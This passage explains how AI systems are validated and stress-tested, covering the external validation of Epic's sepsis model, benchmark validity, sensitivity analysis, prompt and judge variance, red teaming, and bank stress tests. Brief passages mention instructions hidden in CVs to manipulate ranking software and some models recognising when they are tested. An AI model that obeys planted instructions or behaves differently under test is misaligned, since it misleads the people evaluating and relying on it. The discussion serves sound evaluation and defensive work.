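The FDA gives no minimum scores and takes neither of its examples past step 3. It strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk and the plan with its staff early. Early discussion is a sensible substitute for fixed thresholds, because a company that agrees on its criteria beforehand will find it harder to adjust them to fit the results. But it also means outsiders may learn little about how strict those criteria were.

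### From clinical validation to external validation

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, to which the FDA belongs, calls for three kinds of evidence in its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The first shows that scientists have established a link between the software's output and the condition in question. The second shows that the software processes its input correctly. The third, clinical validation, shows that the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients and conditions of care.

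External validation tests a finished model on patients from a different place or period than those used to develop it. Models often perform worse in external validation than in the developer's own tests, because they may have learned patterns specific to the original hospitals, such as which medical tests doctors there order when they are already worried about a patient.

#### A sepsis model in Michigan

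One of the best-known examples is a model developed by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although the FDA had not cleared it and little independent evidence was available.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. For those stays, the researchers counted only the scores the model produced before sepsis began.

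Wong and colleagues' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

They also examined what would happen if the hospital sent an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range:

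| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Doctors were already catching many cases, and the model identified 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all those with sepsis, who had not received antibiotics in time.

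Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model first, as a hospital should before using it. A different threshold would change the figures in the table. A lower one, for example, would find more cases but raise more false alarms. The AUC would stay the same because it takes every threshold into account.

The model's measured performance depended on what it had to predict, however. When Wong and colleagues tested how well it predicted whether sepsis would begin within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76. The definition of sepsis also affects the results, because doctors have no single test for it. The study is strong evidence that hospitals could not rely on Epic's figures without checking them locally, but it covered only one hospital system, so it is weaker evidence of how the model performed elsewhere.

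#### What changed afterwards

In 2022 Epic released an overhauled version of its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

The original model's use of antibiotic orders had been a serious weakness. A model that treats a doctor's order as a warning sign can seem to predict sepsis when it is only repeating the doctor's suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using records of about 77,000 Michigan hospital stays. The original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they used scores from the whole stay, 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for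 sepsis, and 53% when they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors use when they suspect a serious infection.

The model did little better than chance at the point when a warning would have been most useful. The 87% figure could be correct and still mislead a hospital that wanted early warnings. These results don't apply to the 2022 version, which needs its own external validation, ideally at each hospital that retrains it.

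### Approving changes in advance

If every hospital has a slightly different model and retrains it each year, approving one version gives regulators little assurance about the rest. However, fully reviewing every update would take too long.

The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

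A company with a sepsis model might plan to retrain it every year on each hospital's records. The company could promise to release the new version only if, among patients not used in training, it finds at least as many cases as the old one with no more false alarms. Extending a model approved for adults to children would fall outside that plan and need a new application. The AI Act's internal control procedure also allows for changes described in advance, but without an outside review like the FDA's.

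These plans are among the few parts of the FDA's AI policy with final guidance. The agency issued guidance on them in December 2024 and a final version on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025). In July 2026, the US health department's database still listed the FDA's seven-step framework as a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists what the agency plans to do in the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

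| FDA document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change control plans | Planned updates to AI medical devices | Final |
| Lifecycle management | Applications for AI devices and their upkeep | Draft from January 2025; the FDA aims to finalise it by September 2027 |
| Seven-step credibility framework | AI evidence about medicines | Draft from January 2025 |
| Generative AI devices | How to assess and monitor them | Discussion paper; draft guidance planned by September 2027 |

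All of them are recommendations, even when final. A manufacturer can use another method if it satisfies the law.

### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

Generative AI makes validation harder because one system may answer almost any medical question. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the proposed approach as "competency-based". The term is also used in medical training, where examiners judge whether a person can perform particular tasks.

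Any such approach needs tests with construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it names. A model might do well on a test of "clinical reasoning" made up of exam questions because it remembers the answers. Researchers can check for this by changing the wording and details of the questions while keeping the reasoning the same. They can also check whether high scores go with good ratings from experienced doctors and predict how well the model handles real cases. If the scores mostly reflect the model's memory of textbooks, the test should not be called a test of clinical reasoning.

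In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed whether language-model benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmark papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no clear, agreed definition. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, in which researchers use whatever material is easy to obtain. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

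Test questions chosen for convenience can distort a result in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The numbers in these questions are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score gives little information about problems with harder arithmetic.

Leaving out standard errors can matter just as much. If one model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 83%, the first score alone has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or nearly three percentage points. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a buyer who sees only the two scores may choose the second model because its score is higher.

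The review is limited to published academic benchmarks, and regulators and companies may use better or worse tests in private. A paper that omits a definition can still contain sensible questions. But a regulator cannot accept a score as evidence of clinical competence just because the benchmark has "clinical" in its title. For a system that advises patients, the evidence would have to include how real patients describe their symptoms, which details they leave out and what they do after reading the answer.

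## What does sensitivity analysis reveal that a single test score does not?

A test score describes a system under one set of conditions, with one wording of each question and one way of marking the answers. Its standard error accounts for chance in the sample of questions, but not for the choice of wording or marking method. Sensitivity analysis varies the conditions and can reveal that the ranking software penalises career breaks only in older nurses, or that two language models swap rank when an evaluator rewords the instructions.

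Sensitivity analysis traces the uncertainty in an output to particular inputs. Analysts often confuse it with uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the output is. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 24 contained only an uncertainty analysis.

### Changing one input at a time

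The simplest method is to set every input to a baseline value, change one, and record how the output changes. An analyst might take a typical nurse's application, raise the years of experience from five to ten, restore the original figure and then change the postcode. Any change in the score must come from the input the analyst changed, so the results are easy to explain.

However, changing one input at a time covers very few combinations. If two inputs are the sides of a square, this method traces a cross from the centre and never reaches the corners, where both inputs are extreme. Coverage gets much worse as inputs are added. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs, even a sphere containing all the tested points fills only 0.25% of the space of possible combinations.

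A local derivative applies the same idea to very small changes. It is the slope of the output with respect to one input at a chosen point, written ∂*Y*/∂*X*ᵢ. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so one derivative per input is enough. But Saltelli and colleagues could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than a tenth of the papers, while about a third relied on changing one input at a time.

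Analysts may prefer to change one input at a time because changing many together is more likely to crash the model and may produce an inconveniently wide range of results. The crashes are useful, though, because they expose bugs.

### Variance-based indices

Global methods vary all the inputs together. The best-known results are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, which divide the variance of an output *Y* among its inputs. The first-order index measures what an input contributes alone:

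*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

To calculate the index, the analyst fixes *X*ᵢ at some value, averages *Y* over all the other inputs, and measures how much that average varies as *X*ᵢ changes. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) describes the index as the share of the variance in *Y* that would disappear, on average, if *X*ᵢ were fixed.

The total index also counts every interaction that involves the input:

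*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

Here *X*₋ᵢ means all the inputs except *X*ᵢ. The total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew *X*₋ᵢ. When the inputs are independent, the total index is never smaller than the first-order index, and *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) uses the difference between them to measure interactions.

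To see why both are necessary, let *Y* = *X*₁ · *X*₂, where the inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1/3.

- Changing one input from a baseline of zero has no effect, because the other input is still zero. Both derivatives are zero there too.
- The variance of *Y* is E[*X*₁²] · E[*X*₂²] = 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9.
- For any fixed *X*₁, the average of *Y* is *X*₁ · E[*X*₂] = 0. This average never varies, so *S*₁ = 0, and by symmetry *S*₂ = 0.
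- For any fixed *X*₂, the variance of *Y* is *X*₂²/3. Its average is 1/9, the whole variance of *Y*, so *T*₁ = 1, and likewise *T*₂ = 1.

Together, the two inputs determine the output completely, but an analyst who changed one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Their total indices add up to 2 because both include the same interaction, so the indices aren't shares of a whole.

Suppose a company's software for ranking job applicants adds five points for a career break if the applicant is under 40 and deducts five if the applicant is 40 or older. If half the applicants are under 40 and breaks are equally common in both groups, the first-order index for career breaks is zero. The total index is above zero, which would prompt the company to look for the interaction with age.

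To estimate a total index, the analyst draws many random combinations of inputs, runs the model on each, then replaces only *X*ᵢ and runs it again. Half the average squared difference between the paired results estimates the numerator. This amounts to changing one input at a time from many starting points. According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), a standard design for both sets of indices takes *N*(*p* + 2) runs, where *p* is the number of inputs and *N* is the sample size. With ten inputs and a sample of 1,000, that is 12,000 runs. Done one after another, they would take a little over three hours for software that scores an application in a second, but 12,000 hours for an AI agent that works for an hour on each task.

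#### Ranges and correlations

The indices depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. If both inputs in the example run from 0 to 2 instead, an equally wide range, each first-order index rises from 0 to 3/7 and each total index falls from 1 to 4/7. The interaction then accounts for only a seventh of the variance. A company that wanted to show that postcodes hardly affect its rankings could test only postcodes from similar neighbourhoods.

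Correlated inputs, such as age and experience, cause a different problem because the division of variance assumes that inputs are independent. If the analyst varies age and experience separately, the test will include 25-year-olds with 30 years of nursing experience, and the software's treatment of these impossible applicants will affect the result. If the analyst keeps the correlation, the indices become harder to interpret. Software that uses experience but never reads age can have a large first-order index for age, because older applicants tend to have more experience, even though the total index for age is zero. An engineer might dismiss the first-order index as misleading, but a lawyer looking for indirect age discrimination would want to see it.

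### The system's output and the assessor's conclusion

An assessor's conclusion can also be sensitive to how the system is assessed, even when the system's output stays the same. For example, judging versions A and B of the ranking software by recall instead of accuracy reverses the conclusion about which is better, although their rankings don't change. The choice of test data, pass mark or prompt can also reverse a conclusion.

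The two kinds of sensitivity call for different remedies. If a typing error in a CV lowers a nurse's ranking by thirty places, the company should fix its software. If the software passes with one reasonable test set and fails with another, the assessor should report both results or explain why one of the test sets better suits the intended use.

When changing a language model's prompt lowers its test score, it is often hard to tell whether the model gave worse answers or gave the same answers in a form that the marking program doesn't recognise.

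### How much does prompt wording matter?

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recounts an early finding by Sclar and colleagues that formatting choices alone could produce a spread of 76 percentage points in accuracy.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity to prompts came from how answers were scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under a conventional scoring method, which compares the probabilities a model gives to each option. When another language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.005, and the average correlation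 between rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Human annotators also marked some of the answers. For 73% of the questions, all twelve templates led to the same verdict. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, but the template changed the verdict on the other 27%. An average score can hide these changes because gains and losses cancel out, but they matter to a person whose application depends on one answer.

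*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a wider range of changes that left the meaning intact, including typing errors, extra spaces and stray quotation marks. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typing errors and other changes to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrasing |
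|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change would do less damage. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also found that variation between prompts accounted for about half of the variance in whether answers were correct in most open-weight models, and over a quarter in the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares include some of the models' ordinary randomness and are upper limits.

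The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, paraphrasing did little harm to most models, although GPT-5 was an exception. A language model wrote the paraphrases in both studies and may have made the questions clearer. Typing errors do more harm, and an applicant writing a CV on a phone will make many of them.

Changes can also interact, so an evaluator who tests each one separately can miss their combined effect. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to one small model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by as much as 45%, far more than from any single change. The order of the changes also affected the result.

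Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open-source models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They found that larger models and those with supervised fine-tuning were less sensitive to prompt wording, and that including worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. Asking a model to reason step by step helps less. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, it made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall but reduced the loss from altered wording only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

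### When another model does the marking

Language-model judges solve the problem of rigid marking, but evaluators must choose which judge to use. Messing measured the effect of this choice on AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Three judges marked 141 responses, using several versions of the marking instructions. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5%. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that differences between judges made up over 94% of the variance on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, at the default setting.

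Hua and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether GPT or Gemini did the judging. But their judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it. There is no such answer for whether a refusal is firm enough. Judging can be unstable even on an apparently objective task. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), four models answered reading questions and a judge marked them under five paraphrased prompts. The models' rankings changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts, though the samples contained only 100 answers, so models of similar ability could easily swap places.

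A judge and a prompt can also interact, as *X*₁ and *X*₂ did in the worked example. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual study, attributes 8.7% of the variation in scores to the judge, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to the interaction between them. The strategy's share is at least 6.8% when the interaction is included, so an evaluator who looked only at the 1.2% would underestimate how much the strategy matters.

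Adding more test questions doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge and prompt. Messing simulated evaluations based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time after 2,000 comparisons. That share fell further as the sample grew, because the interval narrowed around the result of one particular set-up. In the safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

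Choices about how a test is run can change practical conclusions. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on computer tasks, the uncertainty intervals of 4 out of 16 neighbouring pairs of models do not overlap. When Messing recalculated the intervals to allow for the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, all 16 pairs overlapped. Developers can also exploit this noise by testing many variants and publishing only the best. With 27 variants, a developer could expect to gain 56 rating points on a version of Chatbot Arena with one judge and one prompt, but only 32 with three judges and five prompts. Companies that assess themselves under the AI Act would be sensible to fix their prompts, judges, metrics and thresholds in advance.

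Messing's work also shows that results can depend heavily on which prompts the analyst includes. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, prompt wording explained 2.7% of the variance across four versions of the prompt. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Messing excluded it because it didn't meet the study's rules for equivalent prompts. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

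A stable result can still be wrong, as with the network that consistently misread a stop sign. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered study of essay marking, found that nine of twelve judges were consistent enough after marking each essay once, but their scores were wrong in a direction that differed from judge to judge. Asking the same judge again only "sharpens a biased estimate". To find such an error, an evaluator needs a reference from outside the analysis, such as marks from experienced teachers.

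### Where regulators ask for it

American bank supervisors used to recommend sensitivity analysis by name. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), also known as SR 11-7, advised banks to make small changes to a model's inputs and parameters, where appropriate, and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range. A surprisingly large change in the outputs could mean that the model was unstable. The guidance also suggested varying several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions, which one-at-a-time methods miss, a weakness that Saltelli and colleagues criticise.

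The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to repeat sensitivity analysis periodically and to plan how they would use the results. A bank might rely less on an unstable model, restrict its use or replace it. The regulators expected banks to depend more on sensitivity analysis for models bought from a supplier, since a bank can change the inputs and watch the outputs without seeing the code.

The word "sensitivity" doesn't appear in the 2026 replacement, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's closest advice is that testing may include comparing alternative assumptions and methods. Banks can still analyse sensitivity, and many probably will, but validators seeking a budget for it can no longer cite a sentence that recommends it. This matters most for models bought from outside suppliers. Banks are still supposed to compare these models' predictions with real outcomes, but a loan may take years to default,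 whereas a sensitivity analysis can reveal an unstable model in an afternoon.

Other fields still use the term "sensitivity analysis". The EU's Solvency II directive applies it to a model's output, requiring insurers that calculate their capital requirements with their own models to test how sensitive the results are to key assumptions. ICH E9(R1), the international guidance on clinical trial statistics, applies it to the assessor's conclusion. Researchers examine whether a trial's conclusion holds under different assumptions, for example about patients who dropped out. Saltelli and colleagues also list impact assessment guidelines from the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

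Requiring sensitivity analysis doesn't ensure that people do it well. Saltelli and colleagues often found medical papers that varied all the inputs together to measure the overall uncertainty, but then changed them one at a time to explain it.

The closest official US advice for AI benchmarks is about statistics. Messing describes a February 2026 NIST report that distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents.

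### Sensitivity auditing

Even a thorough analysis covers only the inputs that someone has decided to vary. The ranking company might test every detail of a CV without asking whether passing an interview is the right thing to predict. Andrea Saltelli and others developed "sensitivity auditing" to extend the examination to a model's purpose and framing. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, set out seven rules, which amount to this advice:

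1. Check whether the mathematics is more elaborate than the evidence justifies.
2. Look for hidden assumptions.
3. Check whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty in the inputs.
4. Find the assumptions that matter most before critics do.
5. Make the model open and understandable.
6. Ask whether the model addresses the right question, and who might lose from its use.
7. Carry out thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses.

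Lo Piano and colleagues examine the case of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, in which 79 countries took part in 2018. The organisers publish a standard error for each country's score. The researchers object that the standard error leaves out other sources of error, such as the exclusion of recent immigrants and pupils with special educational needs, which removed over 5% of potential participants in some countries. They would rather tell a government that its rank could be anywhere from fifth to twentieth, if that is what the evidence supports. They also question whether one international standard can fit every curriculum, and whether the test treats education too much as a means to economic growth.

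A statistician could test the objection about excluded pupils by estimating how those pupils would have scored. The objection about economic growth is a political argument, which a sensitivity index can't settle. This is the main weakness of sensitivity auditing as a regulatory tool, because two competent auditors with different values could reach different conclusions about the same model. Lo Piano and colleagues accept that experts can hold different legitimate views, and want the people affected to take part. For the ranking software, that would mean inviting nurses, including some it had ranked low, to discuss what it should predict before anyone measured how sensitive the predictions were.

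## What do stress tests establish, and for whom?

Stress tests of the ranking software, the hospital group and the region would give different results, for different people. Developers and buyers want to know how an AI system fails. But the software could withstand every attack its developer tries, and the hospital group could still be unable to recruit if the developer's cloud supplier went offline for a week, so a firm's managers want to know whether they could carry on without the system. If fifty hospital groups depended on that supplier, a whole region could run short of nurses, so a supervisor wants to know whether many firms could get into trouble together.

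### Stressing an AI system

In a load test, engineers send the software more and more applications until it slows down or fails. They look for both the load at which it fails and how it fails. The type of failure matters because recruiters can read applications by hand if the software visibly crashes, but may never notice if it gives a score of zero to every CV it did not process in time.

Testers can also replace the usual test data with data from different conditions, such as poor scans or CVs from nurses who trained abroad, and measure how far performance falls. The result shows how well the software performs under the conditions they chose, but gives little evidence about how it would perform under others.

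In an adversarial search, testers use each result to choose the next input. To test CV-ranking software, a program might take a low-ranked CV, try hundreds of small changes, keep whichever raises the score most, and repeat. Testers who can see inside a neural network can calculate which changes will have the most effect.

Red teaming is broader, because the people or programs attacking the system can use any method that a real attacker or careless user might find, including ones the specification's writers did not foresee. People are often better at finding new kinds of failure, while programs explore each kind more thoroughly. For example, a red-teamer who finds that an instruction hidden in a CV works might have a language model write a thousand variations on it.

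#### Why random tests miss rare faults

Suppose 1 application in 10,000 triggers a fault that gives the applicant the lowest possible score. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss the fault is:

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The engineer will therefore miss it about 90% of the time, and would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding it. If the software's customers receive 100,000 applications a year in total, about ten applicants a year will suffer from it.

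Now suppose the testers suspect that the software mishandles scanned CVs with two columns. These make up 1% of applications and include every application that triggers the fault. Within that group the failure rate is 1 in 100, so about 300 tests give the same 95% chance of finding the fault. A good guess has cut the number of tests needed by a factor of a hundred. If the testers had searched only digital CVs, they would never have found the fault, however many they tried.

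#### Failures and clean results

One reproducible failure proves that a weakness exists, however strange the search that led to it. A clean result is harder to interpret because it depends on how hard the testers looked. Two people who find nothing in an afternoon with the public version of a product have shown much less than ten people who find nothing in a month with access to its inner workings. A useful report of a clean result therefore states the testers' time, skills, methods and access, and what they counted as a failure.

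The developer can check the testers by planting known faults. If the testers find only two of ten planted faults, their failure to find real ones is weak evidence that there are none. Finding nine is more reassuring, provided that the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. EU law requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. Some of these models can recognise a test, so their clean results need extra caution.

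The number of failures in an adversarial test doesn't show how often a system fails in ordinary use, because testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble. They can sometimes estimate the ordinary failure rate if they know how common those inputs are. For example, if a CV-screening system fails on 3 of 300 scanned two-column CVs, and such CVs make up 1% of applications, these failures affect about 1 application in 10,000. Estimates for deliberate attacks are not stable, because the number of attacks can change quickly. Hundreds of applicants might hide instructions in their CVs next month if the trick spreads online, even if nobody does so now.

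Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A buyer who reads that "2% of attacks succeeded" should find out how many attempts a real attacker could make.

### From a recession to a capital ratio

Bank stress tests are the most developed way to test a firm. They check whether a bank has enough capital, the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The capital ratio is capital divided by the bank's assets, with riskier assets weighted more heavily.

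The test begins with a severe scenario. In one that the Bank of England published in June 2026, trade breaks down, inflation soars and the British economy shrinks sharply, according to Lyon (2026), in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*. Analysts then estimate how many borrowers would default and how much the bank would lose on each one. For an invented bank, the estimates might look like this:

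| Loans | Amount | Share that defaults | Share of each defaulted loan lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | £120bn | 5% | 20% | £1.2bn |
| Consumer loans | £20bn | 15% | 80% | £2.4bn |
| Business loans | £40bn | 12% | 50% | £2.4bn |
| Total | £180bn | | | £6.0bn |

The bank starts with £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14%. During the scenario it earns £4 billion before losses, then loses £6 billion on loans and £1 billion on trading. Ignoring tax and dividends, its capital falls to 14 + 4 − 6 − 1 = £11 billion. The recession also makes its remaining loans riskier, which raises its risk-weighted assets to £110 billion. The ratio is now 10%. If the supervisor has set a pass mark of 7%, the bank passes. A bank that failed might have to raise capital or stop paying dividends.

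This result depends heavily on the default estimates. Suppose the bank chose its borrowers with an AI model trained on prosperous years, and those borrowers default twice as often as the analysts expect. Loan losses rise to £12 billion, capital falls to £5 billion, and the ratio falls to 4.5%, well below the pass mark. An ordinary recession scenario can therefore test a bank's AI only if the analysts doubt the model's own predictions.

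A bank with a good capital ratio may still be unable to keep operating. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October, after it lost access to the short-term funding it relied on. A cyberattack could also stop a well-capitalised bank from making payments. Operational stress tests therefore examine how quickly a bank can restore a service and how much harm the interruption would cause. The hospital group might run a similar test by switching off the ranking software for a week to see whether recruiters can still fill posts.

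### What changes when the shock comes from AI?

#### There is little history to learn from

Analysts use data from earlier recessions to estimate defaults in a future one. They have no comparable record of attackers using the most advanced AI against several banks at once, so they have to work out how such a crisis might unfold before they can estimate its cost.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, attempted this in July 2026. It published three scenarios for AI-enabled cyberattacks in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026):

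- In the best case, defenders use AI well enough to fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them at scale. Firms still face the strain of constant updates and come to depend on a few AI suppliers.
- In the middle case, large firms protect themselves, but attackers or emergency shutdowns disrupt a smaller supplier, a common piece of software or a telecoms network that many of them share.
- In the worst case, AI's offensive abilities improve rapidly and criminals soon obtain them. Known but unfixed weaknesses pile up, and attacks on several firms at once disrupt payments and trading.

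In all three, firms have to update software more often and more quickly, which causes more mistakes and outages. Updates meant to prevent disruption can also cause it, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

The scenarios are indicative and no firm has to pass them, but they are useful to someone designing a test. A bank that has planned only for criminals breaking into its own network would learn from the middle case that it also needs a plan for losing a supplier.

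#### Firms share suppliers

Firms' recovery plans may each be workable alone but not all at once. Suppose ten banks use one AI supplier, and each plans to switch to the same alternative if that supplier fails. If the alternative can take only three new customers, all ten banks can pass their own tests even though seven of the plans would fail in a real crisis. Supervisors can discover this only by comparing the plans or testing the banks together.

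#### Similar models may act alike

Suppose ten investment funds each use an AI agent to manage a portfolio, and each agent has a 10% chance of selling £1 billion of bonds on a day of bad news. If the agents decide independently, the chance that five or more sell is about 0.16%. If they all run on the same model and always react identically, there is a 10% chance that all ten sell at once.

| | Independent agents | Identical agents |
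|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given fund sells | 10% | 10% |
| Average total sales | £1bn | £1bn |
| Chance of sales of £5bn or more | 0.16% | 10% |

A test of any one fund would give the same result in both columns. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee made the same point in November, when it warned that AI agents could speed up movements of money and put pressure on markets even if each agent worked as its owner intended.

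Simultaneous selling has already caused trouble without AI. In autumn 2022, British pension funds and insurers sold government bonds so quickly that the market stopped working properly and the Bank of England had to intervene. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, hedge funds' net sales were about twice as large, but the market coped. The Bank attributes the difference partly to speed, because the 2022 sales took place within a week and the 2026 sales over a month. Pension funds also held larger reserves by 2026, and other investors were willing to buy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. But it supports the concern that AI agents that react in seconds could do more damage than people who sell the same amount slowly.

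### The dispute over AI stress tests in Britain

In January 2026 British MPs on the Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. The committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) found that neither body ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the MPs also urged regulators to abandon a "wait and see" approach.

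Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the "wait and see" charge but agreed that stress tests were a valuable way to understand AI's risks. She said the Bank would use scenario analysis of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets to inform its wider stress tests. The Bank was also working to include AI in cyber and operational tests, and was working with partners abroad to develop simulations of "herding" by trading agents. She said that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, although this could change quickly.

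The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*), but criticised the Treasury for its delay in bringing major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical suppliers. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Treasury expected to make its first decisions on which companies to include during 2026.

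The Bank was clearly doing more than waiting. But scenario analysis inside a central bank doesn't show whether a particular firm could cope, because no firm has to work through the scenario and report what it would do. Breeden's letter described useful preparation for AI-specific tests of firms but included no results from such a test.

#### What has happened since April?

The Bank's next Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, in 2027, is now set to include a scenario involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the test will cover how individual firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services. The Bank is also updating CBEST, a framework for security tests based on intelligence about real attackers, to reflect what attackers can now do.

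Two smaller exercises concern coordination. In October, a group of financial firms and authorities simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. In December, the authorities are due to practise responding to several AI-related incidents at once. Firms seem to accept the need for such exercises, since 88% of respondents to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

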